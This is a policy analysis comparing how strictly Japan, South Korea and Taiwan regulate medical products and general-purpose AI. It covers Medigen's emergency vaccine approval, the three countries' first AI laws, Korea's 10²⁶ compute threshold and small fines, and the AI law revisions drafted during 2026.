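The government had faced a harder decision in May 2021, when Taiwan had its first large outbreak of COVID-19 and very little vaccine. That month it agreed to buy five million doses from Medigen, a local company, before the results of the company's mid-stage trial were known. On 10 June, the day Medigen announced those results, the regulator published its standard for emergency approval. The regulator would accept a local vaccine that produced antibody levels comparable to those in people who had received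 AstraZeneca's, without waiting for a large trial to show that the vaccine prevented illness.

About 3,800 people had taken part in Medigen's trial, far more than in any of the early cell therapy trials. Their antibody levels were more than three times those in the comparison group, and the regulator approved the vaccine in July. Opposition politicians accused the government of favouring a domestic company, and many countries did not recognise travellers who had received the vaccine as vaccinated.

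However, the regulator rejected a second Taiwanese vaccine in August because its antibody levels were too low, even though Taiwan still needed more doses. An agency that only wanted to help local industry would have approved both. European regulators accepted a similar antibody comparison in 2022 for a vaccine from the French company Valneva, though Valneva had tested its vaccine against an established one in a single randomised trial. The greater weakness in Taiwan was that the government bought a vaccine before its own agency had judged it.

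### How strict are the medical rules?

The ratings below cover cell and gene therapies and, for Taiwan, the emergency vaccines.

| Dimension | Japan | South Korea | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Binding | Binding | Binding |
| Scope | Wide, but clinics face easier rules than manufacturers | Wide, with easier rules for hospitals | Wide, with easier rules for hospitals |
| Timing | Approval before sale, but proof of benefit can come years later | Approval before sale, with some proof due later | Approval before sale, with proof due within five years |
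| Sanctions | Serious, including loss of approval | Serious, but slow to compensate patients | Serious, including large fines for unlicensed providers |
| Independence | Fairly good: a separate agency reviews the evidence, but the ministry decides | Fairly good: a separate ministry under the prime minister | Mixed: the regulator belongs to the health ministry, which also bought the vaccine |
| Actual enforcement | Firm with HeartSheet in the end, after a long delay | Missed the wrong cells in Invossa, then acted quickly | Rejected one local vaccine, but the 2024 laws are untested |

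Each government kept approval binding but reduced the evidence companies need at the start. This change is less visible than replacing a law with guidelines. Its effect on patients depends mostly on whether the regulator collects the missing evidence on time.

Products that faced the least foreign scrutiny could stay on sale longest. Terumo's HeartSheet had not been approved or sold outside Japan by March 2024, so the company never had to convince a second regulator. Kolon had to satisfy a foreign regulator as well as Korea's, and it lost its Korean licence within two years of its product's first sale.

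## The AI laws of Korea, Japan and Taiwan as first written

Governments could add new rules to old safety laws in driving, chip-making and medicine, but they had much less to build on with general-purpose AI. The three parliaments passed their first AI laws within twelve months of each other: South Korea's AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, Japan's AI Promotion Act on 28 May 2025, and Taiwan's AI Basic Act on 23 December 2025.

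All three laws mention competitiveness. Article 1 of the Korean act combines the protection of "human rights and dignity" with "strengthening national competitiveness" (CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, 2025). Taiwan's purpose clause and Japan's basic principles also refer to international competitiveness. The laws differ much more in what companies must do and what happens if they don't.

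### South Korea's duties for companies

A parliamentary subcommittee merged 20 bills into the Korean act in November 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. Most of the act concerns promoting AI, and lawmakers put the share at 80 to 90 per cent, according to *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* (Lee, 2026). A rough count is consistent with that, since only six of the original 43 articles (31 to 36) place duties on companies. Parliament had added three more articles by the time the law took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the article titles published by the Korea Legislation Research Institute (2026). All three concern promotion, such as help with the cost of using AI products.

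The duties apply to developers and to companies that offer products or services using someone else's AI. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) warns that these two groups do not match the "providers" and "deployers" of the EU's AI Act. Foreign companies have the same duties if their AI affects people in South Korea. A person or business that only receives an AI product is a "user" and has no duties.

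A company that offers generative AI, which produces text, images, sound or video, must tell users in advance and label the output. According to Eichen's article for the privacy association IAPP, the government's decree and guidelines allow a watermark that only a machine can read for most output, as long as the company also tells the user once in readable form. They require a label that people can see on deepfakes, and in a video the logo must stay on screen throughout. Companies don't have to give notice where the use of AI is obvious or purely internal.

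Under the law, high-impact AI means systems that can seriously affect life, safety or basic rights in certain areas. These areas, listed in Article 2, include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear plants, police use of biometric data, hiring, loans, transport, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add other areas by decree. Before offering any AI product, a company must check whether the product is high-impact. If it is, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain the results as far as the technology allows, protect users, keep people in charge of the system and keep records of all this for five years. It must also post the main points, except trade secrets, on its website or at its premises.

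Unlike the EU's AI law, the act does not ban any use of AI. It also makes the assessment of effects on basic rights optional. A company "shall endeavor" to carry one out, and public bodies must give priority to assessed products when they buy high-impact AI. This incentive does not reach companies that sell only to private customers.

### When the frontier safety duty applies

Article 32 contains the duty that matters most for frontier AI, which Korean officials call high-performance AI. The act left the details to a presidential decree, which the president signed the day before both took effect, according to Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* (2026). Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026) sets out the final version. A developer has the duty only if all three of these statements are true of its model:

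- Its training used at least 10²⁶ calculations in total.
- It uses state-of-the-art technology.
- It is likely to have a wide and serious effect on people's basic rights. Eichen's summary adds life and safety.

The compute threshold of 10²⁶ applies to the total number of calculations used to train a model. Some English accounts, including an English version of the ministry's own press release, give it as calculations "per second", which would measure a computer's speed. A data centre performing 4 × 10¹⁹ useful calculations a second would take about 29 days to reach 10²⁶.

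The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk once its training exceeds 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the Korean threshold. The Ministry of Science and ICT's *Draft Enforcement Decree of the Basic Act on Artificial Intelligence* cites 10²⁶ as the American standard and mentions the lower European one. It also says the ministry had "focused on promoting rather than regulating", in view of international trends and the growth of the domestic industry, which is fairly direct evidence that competitiveness influenced the decree. Korean developers have generally used less computing than the leading American ones, so the Korean threshold would probably reach American models first.

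The two other conditions narrow the duty further. A model trained with 10²⁶ calculations could stop being covered once it no longer counts as state of the art, even though it would be just as dangerous. A model with the same abilities that was trained with fewer calculations would never have been covered.

A developer that does have the duty must manage risks throughout the model's life. Eichen says that under the guidelines, which are not legally binding, the developer should look for faults and possible misuse, partly by having testers attack the model, and update its assessment every quarter. The assessors should be independent of the development, business and marketing teams. After a safety incident, such as a loss of control over the system, the developer should report to the ministry within 24 hours, describe its first response within seven days and, within 15 days, explain how it resolved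 the problem.

The developer must also send the ministry its safety documents within three months of establishing that the model meets the conditions. These duties do not amount to a licence, because the developer reports its own findings and can release the model without waiting for the ministry's approval.

*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials described the duty as a world first. The EU had applied its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025, and California's law on frontier models had taken effect three weeks before Korea's, so the description is true only if it refers to individual countries.

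### A model for hiring

Suppose a developer trains a model with 5 × 10²⁵ calculations. A software firm builds the model into a tool that ranks job applicants, and an employer uses the tool to fill 20 posts from 2,000 applications.

Article 32 does not apply, however capable or dangerous the model is, because its training used only half the Korean threshold. That is five times the level at which EU law presumes a systemic risk. Training the model further with another 5 × 10²⁵ calculations would bring the total to the Korean threshold, but the duty would still depend on the other two conditions.

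The hiring tool may still be high-impact AI, since hiring is on the list, depending on how much the tool influences the decision. If the recruiter looks only at the 100 highest-ranked applicants, the tool has in effect rejected 1,900 people, and it is probably high-impact. If a recruiter with the authority to decide reads every application and treats the ranking as one factor among several, the guidelines would generally leave the tool out of the category. The employer controls how the ranking is used, but the software firm has to classify the tool before anyone uses it. The firm can ask the ministry, though a court does not have to accept the ministry's answer. The ministry normally answers within 30 days and can extend that once by another 30.

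If the tool is high-impact, the software firm has a developer's duties as well as a service provider's, because it has built a general-purpose model into a high-impact system. The employer seems to be only a "user". The firm must notify users in advance, so it has to tell the employer clearly that the tool relies on AI. It is much less clear that anyone must tell the applicants. The act recognises them as "affected persons" and states the principle that they can get an explanation, but applicants who don't know about the tool are unlikely to ask for one.

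Now suppose the tool ranks women lower and the firm never wrote a risk plan. The ministry's release gives sex discrimination against job seekers as an example of what an impact assessment should find, but the firm didn't have to do one. Other Korean laws forbid the discrimination itself. Under the AI act, the ministry could order the firm to write the plan and fine it only if it ignored the order. But if the firm had failed to tell the employer about the AI, the ministry could fine it at once.

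### Fines of 30 million won

The highest fine is 30 million won, or about US$20,000. The table shows how a company can incur it.

| Duty | What can follow a breach |
|---|---|
| Tell users in advance about generative or high-impact AI | A fine |
| Label generated output, including deepfakes | An order to comply, then a fine for ignoring it |
| Take the safety measures for high-impact AI | An order to comply, then a fine for ignoring it |
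| Manage and report the risks of frontier models | An order to comply, then a fine for ignoring it |
| Appoint a representative in South Korea, for some foreign companies | A fine |
| Assess the effects of high-impact AI on basic rights | Nothing, because the duty is only to make an effort |

Most of the safety duties thus carry only an indirect penalty. Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026) confirms this for high-impact AI. Lee gives the example of Grok, a model from the American company xAI that could turn ordinary photographs into sexual images in January 2026. Lee writes that xAI would face a fine for leaving out the label. According to Shin & Kim, the ministry would first have to order xAI to add the label.

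The act's only prison sentence, of up to three years, is for people who leak a company's confidential information that they learned while carrying out duties under the act. Many laws punish officials who reveal secrets, but the act has no comparable penalty for a company whose AI endangers the public.

The ministry has announced a grace period of at least one year, during which it will generally not investigate companies or impose these fines, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the ministry had refused to suspend the duties themselves, so companies still have to comply.

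Lawyers describe the ministry's remaining powers differently. Shin & Kim include orders to comply among the measures on hold, while Eichen warns companies that the ministry can still issue them. The two accounts are compatible because Article 40 still allows the ministry to demand documents, inspect premises and order a company to stop a practice, but the ministry has promised to use these powers only in exceptional cases. It could end that policy without asking parliament. Postponing investigations also makes some of the exceptional cases harder to find. The ministry will probably hear about a death, but it might need an investigation to discover that a hiring tool discriminates against women.

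A foreign company with no office in South Korea must appoint a representative there if its worldwide revenue in the previous year was at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million), its revenue from AI services was at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million), or it averaged at least a million daily Korean users in the last three months of the year. The representative submits frontier safety reports and helps the company meet its duties for high-impact AI.

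The ministry weakened one other test while drafting the decree. Under the November 2025 draft, a foreign company also needed a representative if the ministry had asked it for data after an incident. Under the final version, this test requires a representative only if the ministry has fined the company for ignoring an order. Hardly any company can fall under it while fines are on hold.

### Toothless or overreaching?

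The privacy lawyer Kyoungsic Min thinks the Korean act is too weak to matter, while the think tank ITIF thinks it regulates too much. Both wrote about the draft decree of September 2025, so some of their objections no longer apply to the final text.

Min is right about the fines. For a company with revenue of 1 trillion won, 30 million won is 0.003 per cent of annual revenue. The EU's highest fine for a company is €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The ministry can order a company to halt an unlawful practice, which might cost it far more than a fine, but the penalty for ignoring that order is again at most 30 million won. A large company that values its reputation in South Korea would probably obey, but the fine would be only a small part of the reason.

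Min's claims about how few companies the law covers are less convincing. He argued that only the largest technology companies would have to appoint a representative, but a medium-sized company could easily reach the threshold of 10 billion won in AI revenue. He also thought that a company using another firm's AI would escape most of its responsibilities if the developer had met its own. Eichen reads the final rules more narrowly. The company can adopt the developer's measures if it hasn't substantially changed the system, but it must tailor them to its own use and remains responsible for human oversight and documentation.

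Min expected very few models ever to reach 10²⁶ calculations, but more will reach a fixed threshold as training runs grow. If the largest runs doubled in size every year, they would grow tenfold in little more than three years. The condition that a model be state of the art will probably do more than the threshold to keep the number of covered models small.

ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea’s AI Policy* (2025) objects that the act defines an AI system so broadly that it could include statistical models in a spreadsheet. That is a fair reading, but for most such systems the company would have no further duties after its initial check. It might have further duties if the spreadsheet decides who gets a loan. Loan applicants have the same interest in a fair decision whether the software is old or new, so the broad definition is easier to defend than ITIF suggests.

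ITIF also argues that computing power is a poor measure of danger, because a small amount of extra training can greatly change what a model does and better methods can produce the same abilities with less computing. The final decree partly addresses this by adding the conditions about technology and likely harm, so a harmless model is not subject to the duty just because it is large. The duty still does not cover dangerous models below the threshold.

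The act's duties for generative, high-impact and frontier AI are the same for foreign and Korean companies, so ITIF goes too far when it says the act holds foreign companies to stricter rules. The representative required of foreign companies gives officials a contact in the country, which they already have with a domestic company.

ITIF's best objection is that Article 34 regulates paperwork more than performance. The article requires a risk plan but sets no maximum error rate for medical or hiring systems, so a company could complete every document and still sell a bad product. Civic groups make much the same complaint. Although ITIF wanted a grace period, it also recommends larger penalties for systemic or repeated breaches.

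The two criticisms are therefore compatible. The act's documentation requirements can burden a small company even if it is careful, while a reckless large company can afford the fine and may not be deterred. Lee reports a December 2025 survey of 101 Korean AI start-ups in which 98 per cent did not feel ready to comply. The survey took place before the government signed the final decree, so the result may reflect uncertainty as much as cost.

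Min expected real oversight of AI to come from South Korea's privacy law instead. Some evidence supports this. In February 2025, almost a year before the AI act took effect, the privacy regulator halted new downloads of the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek over possible breaches of the privacy law. But that law covers only harm that involves personal data, so it would not apply to a model that helped someone attack a power station.

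### Japan's inquiries and advice

Japan's AI Promotion Act has 28 articles and took full effect on 1 September 2025. Most of it requires the government to support AI research, computing facilities, training and education, and to adopt a basic plan. The government must also publish guidelines, in line with international norms, on the proper development and use of AI. The Act has no fines, compute threshold or list of high-impact uses.

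Article 16 comes closest to a safety power. The state gathers information about AI in Japan and abroad and analyses cases in which misuse has violated people's rights. It can then give companies guidance, advice or information, or take "other necessary measures". That phrase might allow it to publicly name a company that behaved badly, though the article doesn't mention this. Officials get no power to enter an office, seize documents or stop a product.

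Article 7 requires businesses that develop, sell or use AI to cooperate with government measures, but sets no penalty for refusing. Japan's Administrative Procedure Act also forbids officials to punish a company for declining to follow their guidance. The duty to cooperate may make refusing embarrassing, but it doesn't make the guidance legally binding.

If the hiring tool from the Korean example were used in Japan and ranked women lower, the software firm would not have broken any specific duty under the AI law. Officials could study the case and advise the firm to correct the tool. Japan's employment and privacy laws would still apply, and the government relied on such laws when it chose not to write new prohibitions. That is reasonable for discrimination, which was already illegal, but less reassuring for frontier models, because no older law requires a developer to test whether its model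 could help someone build a weapon.

A Japanese company that hopes for subsidies or public contracts has good reason to follow official guidance anyway. A large American developer might also cooperate to protect its reputation, but it depends much less on Japanese ministries.

A supplementary provision in Japan's law requires the government to review how the law is working as conditions change at home and abroad, and to act on what it finds. A government that later wanted binding duties could therefore present them as the result of a planned review rather than as an admission that the first law was too weak.

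### Taiwan's duties for its own government

Taiwan's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. Most of its 20 articles are instructions to the government. Article 4 lists seven principles for AI:

- sustainable development and well-being
- human autonomy
- privacy and data governance
- security and safety
- transparency and explainability
- fairness and non-discrimination
- accountability

The act requires the government to promote AI while preventing uses that harm people's lives, freedom or property, or that lead to unlawful discrimination. It sets no fines for companies. The provision closest to a duty on industry requires clear warnings on products that the authorities classify as high-risk. Developers are exempt from the act's liability rules during research, until they test a system in real conditions or offer it as a product.

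The National Science and Technology Council, which funds research and oversees the science parks, is the lead authority for the act. The Ministry of Digital Affairs develops a system for classifying AI risks and helps other ministries use it. Those ministries then write the rules for their own industries. This division of responsibilities partly reflects how the law came about. The council published a first draft in July 2024 and the digital ministry later took over the bill, but parliament gave the leading role to the council.

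In the hiring example, the software firm would have to wait for the labour ministry to decide whether such tools are high-risk and what requirements follow. This could produce better rules than a single national list, because labour officials know how companies recruit, but it could also leave the firm without any rules for a long time. General-purpose models fit this system least well because they can write both job advertisements and computer viruses, so no single ministry is obviously responsible for them.

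### Who promotes AI and who polices it

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT writes the national AI plan and supports the industry, but it also enforces the act. Its minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, ran LG's AI research arm before joining the government in 2025. He called the decree a "cornerstone" of the country's effort to become one of the top three AI powers, an unusual description of rules partly meant to restrain companies. The ministry also runs a help desk for companies with questions about their duties. According to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, it does so through the Korea Software Industry Association, whose members have to follow the law.

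The National AI Strategy Committee, which the president chairs, sits above the ministry. If the committee recommends changing a rule, Article 8 requires the responsible ministry to draw up a plan for doing so. ITIF fears that this makes the committee a "master regulator" without the expertise of the health or transport ministry. The committee, which was created to make the country more competitive, can also use the article to press those ministries for looser safety rules or for stricter ones.

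Japan's AI Promotion Act created an AI Strategic Headquarters to promote AI. The prime minister leads it, and every minister is a member. The act has no separate enforcer because it contains almost no enforceable rules. Existing authorities, such as the privacy regulator, still handle breaches of other laws.

Taiwan's two bodies also promote what they oversee. The science council wants Taiwanese research to succeed, and the digital ministry has a department for developing the digital industry. The ministries that will write the sector rules have more varied interests, since health officials have less reason to favour AI companies than economic officials do.

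Each country also has a public body that tests AI or studies its risks, but none can punish a company.

South Korea opened its AI safety institute in November 2024, before parliament passed the act. The institute is part of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a state-funded laboratory that develops technology for Korean industry. Article 12 of the act gave it a legal basis under the science ministry. It analyses risks, develops testing methods and works with similar bodies abroad. ITIF wants parliament to authorise the institute to test systems already in use, record failures and publish the results. This would give the ministry evidence that did not come from the companies.

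Japan's institute opened in February 2024 and is part of the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which is under the industry ministry, METI. Other ministries also take part. The institute publishes guides to evaluating AI systems and works on international standards, and companies cooperate with it voluntarily.

Taiwan's digital ministry opened its AI Product and System Evaluation Center in December 2023. The center tests products, including language models, for qualities such as accuracy, fairness and security. It belongs to the department that promotes the digital industry, so a good result can help a company sell its product. That gives companies a reason to volunteer, but those that expect a bad result can choose not to take part.

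All three bodies have the technical skills that Japan's nuclear regulator lacked before Fukushima, or at least a mandate to acquire them. However, they are close to the industry's promoters, and they need a company's consent to examine a model before release.

### The three texts compared

The table scores each law from 0 to 2 on each dimension of stringency, based on the law as it first took effect. Actual enforcement has no score because none of the laws had a record of it yet.

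| Dimension | South Korea | Japan | Taiwan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | 2: mostly binding duties | 1: a vague duty to cooperate | 0: principles, and duties for the government |
| Scope | 1: includes foreign firms, but few frontier models | 2: almost any business that develops, sells or uses AI | 0: few companies affected until ministries write their rules |
| Timing | 1: duties apply, but penalties are on hold | 1: guidelines apply early, inquiries mostly follow harm | 0: depends on later rules |
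| Sanctions | 1: small and mostly indirect fines | 0: none | 0: none |
| Independence | 0: the promoting ministry enforces | 0: the promoting headquarters leads | 1: varies by ministry |

Japan's total score comes within a point of South Korea's, but the two laws are less alike than that suggests. Japan earns most of its points for guidance that companies may decline to follow. A Korean company that ignores its duties is breaking the law even during the grace period, and the ministry could begin enforcing those duties without a new act of parliament. A Japanese or Taiwanese minister could not fine a company for unsafe AI without first finding another law it had broken or persuading parliament to pass a new one.

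## Enforcement and revision of the AI laws during 2026

By November 2026 the Japanese government was drafting penalties for an AI law that had been in full effect for little more than a year. South Korea spent 2026 working out how to revise its binding duties, and Taiwan published a method for its ministries to use when writing their own rules.

### Japan's second plan

The Japanese cabinet adopted a second AI Basic Plan on 14 July 2026, less than seven months after the first. The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) keeps the main aim of making Japan the most AI-friendly country in the world, but acknowledges that by 2025 the country had fallen further behind faster-growing economies in its use of AI and in private investment. The cabinet wants every organisation to rethink its work on the assumption that AI will do part of it. Japan would concentrate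 on AI built for particular industries and on AI that controls robots and other machines, because its factories, shipyards and hospitals hold data that few foreign developers have.

The cabinet was more worried about risk than it had been in December. In its first plan, it had listed cyberattacks among several dangers, but in the second it warned that "cybersecurity threats are materializing". It was especially concerned about AI agents, which carry out a series of actions by themselves and might find a weakness in a computer system, plan an attack and revise the plan. The cabinet also mentioned chains of malfunctions and doubts about who is responsible when an agent does harm.

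The government promised to continuously review its rules, including the AI Promotion Act, and to make its Article 16 inquiries more agile. It also promised to recruit technical staff for the AI safety institute and have the institute test the most capable models for national security dangers.

The plan also calls for "AI sovereignty", which includes avoiding too much dependence on any one country or company. For example, the government wants to be able to choose between models in the AI service it provides to its employees. This policy mainly concerns supply, but it also matters for safety rules, because a ministry that can switch models is in a better position to make demands of a foreign developer.

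Companies had little time to influence the plan through the formal consultation. The Japan Association of New Economy, a business federation, complained in June that the government had allowed less than a week for comments, and asked for about a month. It had already made a similar complaint about the official AI guidelines. In the autumn, the government set up a working group on the AI law, where industry had a better chance to be heard.

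### Inquiries that companies could ignore

The working group first met on 28 October. Its seven members are three professors, two lawyers, the chief executive of the AI company ABEJA and a representative of the business federation Keidanren. None represents a consumer group. Akihisa Shiozaki, state minister at the Cabinet Office, told them that it was no longer enough to debate whether to tighten or loosen regulation, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026). The ruling Liberal Democratic Party had used similar language in May, when its white paper, 自由民主党's *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), called for a shift from the "strength of regulation" to the "design of trust". Neither statement commits the government or the party to a stricter or looser law.

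The existing law also let companies refuse to help with Article 16 inquiries without penalty. 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) reports that, according to the working group's outline of 18 November, some companies did not cooperate with such inquiries. The outline does not identify the companies or the inquiries.

Less than a year after Cabinet Office slides presented the act as a model for the world in November 2025, an official working group was discussing which parts of it did not work. Members pointed out that Article 16 concerns violations that have already happened, so it was unclear whether officials could ask for a report when they only feared harm. They also noted that industry-specific laws mostly regulate how people use AI, which leaves the development and testing of models unregulated.

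One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026) warned companies in August not to ignore Japan's AI act just because it has no penalties. The law firm found that only one of the act's 28 articles really addresses companies, but that official guidelines set out how they should behave. A company that needs nothing from a Japanese ministry has less reason to follow this advice.

The companies' refusals gave Japanese officials a more concrete argument for binding powers than a forecast of future dangers would have. If the companies were foreign, Japan is turning to law because administrative guidance doesn't work on firms that don't depend on its ministries. If they were Japanese, guidance has become less effective even with domestic firms.

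### What the AI companies asked for

On 11 November the working group heard from three Japanese companies (NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions) and three American ones (Anthropic, Google and OpenAI). The Cabinet Office kept the papers from Sakana AI and OpenAI private, but 日本時事新聞 describes what three of the other four companies wanted.

Anthropic argued that voluntary efforts by developers were not enough. It supported clear rules and government supervision, but only for developers of the most advanced models. It suggested mandatory reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. It also wanted countries to accept one another's evaluations and reports, so that a developer would need only one of each. Under its proposal, reports to the Hiroshima AI Process, an international scheme led by Japan, would count towards the legal duty.

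Google warned against a rigid approach and asked the government not to impose duties that apply before a company releases its AI. It wanted any duty to report incidents to be limited to cases such as actual serious harm in Japan, and to fit the existing system for reporting cyber incidents. It also wanted the same safety standards for all companies, regardless of size or nationality, including those that let anyone download their models.

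SB Intuitions, a subsidiary of the Japanese technology group SoftBank, was worried about having to hand over trade secrets. It argued that if the rules didn't apply to foreign services, the burden would fall mainly on companies that took precautions in Japan.

The companies that made these requests would benefit from them. A developer that already reports to regulators elsewhere saves money if Japan accepts the same documents, and a Japanese developer gains if its foreign rivals face the same duties. A week later, the working group promised in its outline to take account of foreign rules, protect trade secrets, avoid duplicate reports and cover foreign services.

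This overlap does not prove that the companies shaped the law. The draft that officials had prepared for the meeting where the companies spoke already contained safety duties, reports, recommendations and orders, and members had raised the problem of foreign companies in October. The companies may have influenced the limits of the duties more than the decision to create them.

### The Japanese draft

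The outline of 18 November rejects regulating the development or use of AI as such and keeps the basic policy of promoting AI to raise international competitiveness. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover most risks. The new duties would apply only to AI powerful enough to play a central part in serious harm, such as a cyberattack, an attack with biological or nuclear weapons, or unexpected behaviour by the AI that severely disrupts society.

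For AI of this kind, the outline proposes:

- a duty to take safety measures
- reports to the government after serious harm and whenever officials ask for them
- government powers to recommend safety measures and to order them
- penalties for breaking the reporting duty or an order
- a larger role for the AI safety institute

The law would cover a foreign company's service once its use in Japan reached a certain level. It would probably exempt AI with a narrow, low-risk purpose. The working group is reluctant to impose the same duties on a company that merely builds another firm's model into its product. The duties fall on providers of AI services, so they seem not to cover a developer that has trained a dangerous model but uses it only internally.

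On 27 November the Japanese government presented the outline of a bill. According to *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, providers of advanced AI would have to take measures to prevent cyberattacks, and the drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind. IT之家, citing the Kyodo news agency, described a wider aim that included preventing AI from going out of control. The government still has to finish the bill and submit it to parliament.

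If criminals used an American company's model to break into a Japanese hospital's computers, the company would have to report the incident and answer officials' questions. If officials found its safeguards poor, they could recommend improvements and then order them. The company would face a penalty if it failed to report or disobeyed the order. If it reported promptly and made the improvements, it would face none, even if it had neglected its duty to take safety measures before the attack by skipping tests that would have shown what the model could do.

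This penalty is indirect, like most of those in the Korean act. IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026) relays an earlier Kyodo report that the purpose was to deal with malicious companies that refuse to consult the government. The draft suits that purpose, but it would do less to deter a careless company that does consult the government.

The size of the penalties is less certain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about US$628,000), up to a year in prison for individuals, and inspections of company premises. The Jiji Press report confirms that companies could be punished for disobeying orders but gives no amounts.

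The table compares the rules for the most capable models. The European and Californian figures come from the working group's papers.

| | Models covered | Highest fine | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Presumed to pose a systemic risk from 10²⁵ calculations | 3 per cent of worldwide sales or €15 million | Breaking the rules |
| California | From 10²⁶ calculations | US$1 million | Breaking the rules |
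| South Korea | From 10²⁶ calculations, with two further conditions | 30 million won (about US$20,000) | Ignoring an order |
| Japan (draft) | Depends on ability and use in Japan, with the line undecided | Reportedly 100 million yen | Breaking the reporting duty or an order |

If the reported figure is right, Japan's highest fine would be about thirty times South Korea's. For a company with annual revenue of US$10 billion, it would still be less than 0.01 per cent of that revenue. The threat of prison might worry executives more, but only those whom the Japanese authorities could reach.

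Members of the working group doubted that a compute threshold would be enough, because developers will need less and less compute to reach a given level of ability. They suggested also measuring what a model can do. That would catch a dangerous model trained with little compute, but only once someone had tested it. The safety institute could run the tests if it had access to the model, but the outline does not specify how far the institute's role will extend.

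### Sixteen thousand rules under review

While one panel was drafting new duties, other officials were looking for rules that hinder the use of AI. *Japan plant umfassende Gesetzesreformen für den Einsatz künstlicher Intelligenz* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the government wants to review more than 16,000 laws, regulations and other rules to make AI easier to use. The July plan had called for a fundamental review like this and a team in the Cabinet Secretariat to coordinate it.

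A new panel on AI and digital reform first met on 24 November. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), its two main questions are how much of the work now reserved for licensed professionals AI may do, and who is responsible for a contract that an AI agent makes, for example when the agent places an order that exceeds the customer's budget. The panel plans to set out its basic approach by the end of the year, which is also when Kyodo expected the government's full plan for the AI law.

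Clear rules on contracts could make companies more careful, because somebody would have to pay for an agent's mistakes. Changes to licensing, however, could reduce safety. The law reserves a pharmacist's work for licensed people mainly to protect patients. Letting AI do part of that work would loosen a safety rule, even if the government calls the change digital reform. The effect on patients would depend on whether the AI had to pass a test as demanding as the pharmacist's.

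By July 2026, parliament had amended the privacy law to ease the consent rule that the government had promised to review in the first Basic Plan. The amendment lets a company pass on personal data without consent if the recipient uses it only for AI development or similar statistical work, and it introduces penalties for breaking these conditions. It became law in about half a year, whereas the government did not begin drafting duties for powerful models until after the second plan.

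Japan is tightening the rules for a few very capable models while loosening them for the many companies that want to use AI. The new duties would not cover harm to a patient whose illness a narrow medical AI system misses. That patient depends on existing medical rules, which are the kind the wider review could change.

### South Korea's amendments

South Korea's parliament passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024 by 260 votes to 1, but the law needed revision almost as soon as it took effect. The grace period runs until at least January 2027, so even if the science ministry fined nobody during it, that would be little evidence of how strictly the ministry will enforce the act later.

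In late March 2026, two months after the act took effect, the ministry formed a study group of about 50 people, with separate sections for scholars, industry and civil society. According to 이 (2026), in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*, a smaller group began turning their ideas into legal text in September. The smaller group is also considering AI agents and robots, and may draft two or more versions of an article where the sections disagree sharply. The ministry planned to pursue the changes in the last quarter of the year.

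Members of parliament introduced amendment bills without waiting for the study group. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counts nine between 22 June and 3 August. One, from members of the opposition People Power Party, would have the state designate and manage models that could seriously threaten national security or public safety. This power could cover dangerous models below the act's compute threshold, to which the current frontier duty does not apply.

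Members of the ruling Democratic Party wanted companies to set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do, and public bodies to check an AI system's security before using it. A bill from the small Progressive Party would classify systems that assign tasks or manage staff as high-impact AI. The act already covers hiring, but an employee may be subject to a task-assignment or management system every day for years.

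Other bills would reduce or clarify duties. One from the Democratic Party would end the labelling requirement where AI only helps with simple editing, such as generating a background or correcting colours. Ahn Cheol-soo of the People Power Party proposed dividing the labelling duty so that the developer would add a machine-readable mark and the company offering the service would add a visible one. Another Democratic Party bill would state in law that companies may train AI on non-personal data.

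Both large parties produced bills to make the act stricter and bills to make it easier to comply with. The direction depended more on the subject than on the party. Lawmakers proposed new duties on security, agents and employment, but tried to ease the rules on labels and training data. They could consistently support both kinds of bill, because a designation power would affect only a few models, whereas labelling is a routine cost for many Korean companies.

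### A framework for future AI laws

On 6 November the National AI Strategy Committee adopted principles for all future AI legislation. Members of parliament had introduced 477 bills mentioning AI in about 29 months, compared with 170 in the previous parliament's full four-year term. Under the new principles, ministries should amend the AI Basic Act or another existing law before proposing a separate one (김, 2026, *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*). Ministries should also focus on clarifying existing standards for companies instead of adding duties.

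The committee made three exceptions. Ministries should consider a separate law for defence and national security, because the AI Basic Act does not apply to them. They may also propose one when industry needs it quickly to stay competitive, as with AI data centres. They should seek rapid legislation if the risk that misused AI will harm people's lives, health or basic rights has become real and existing laws can't easily deal with it.

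The exceptions require less evidence for industry laws than for safety laws. A ministry can justify a data centre law by predicting that South Korea will otherwise fall behind, but to justify a new safety law it has to show that a risk has already materialised. This may not matter much for deepfakes, because the first victims appear quickly and parliament can respond. But if a model can help someone make a weapon, the first undeniable evidence might be an attack. Ministries could still act early if a laboratory test of the model is enough to show that the risk is real.

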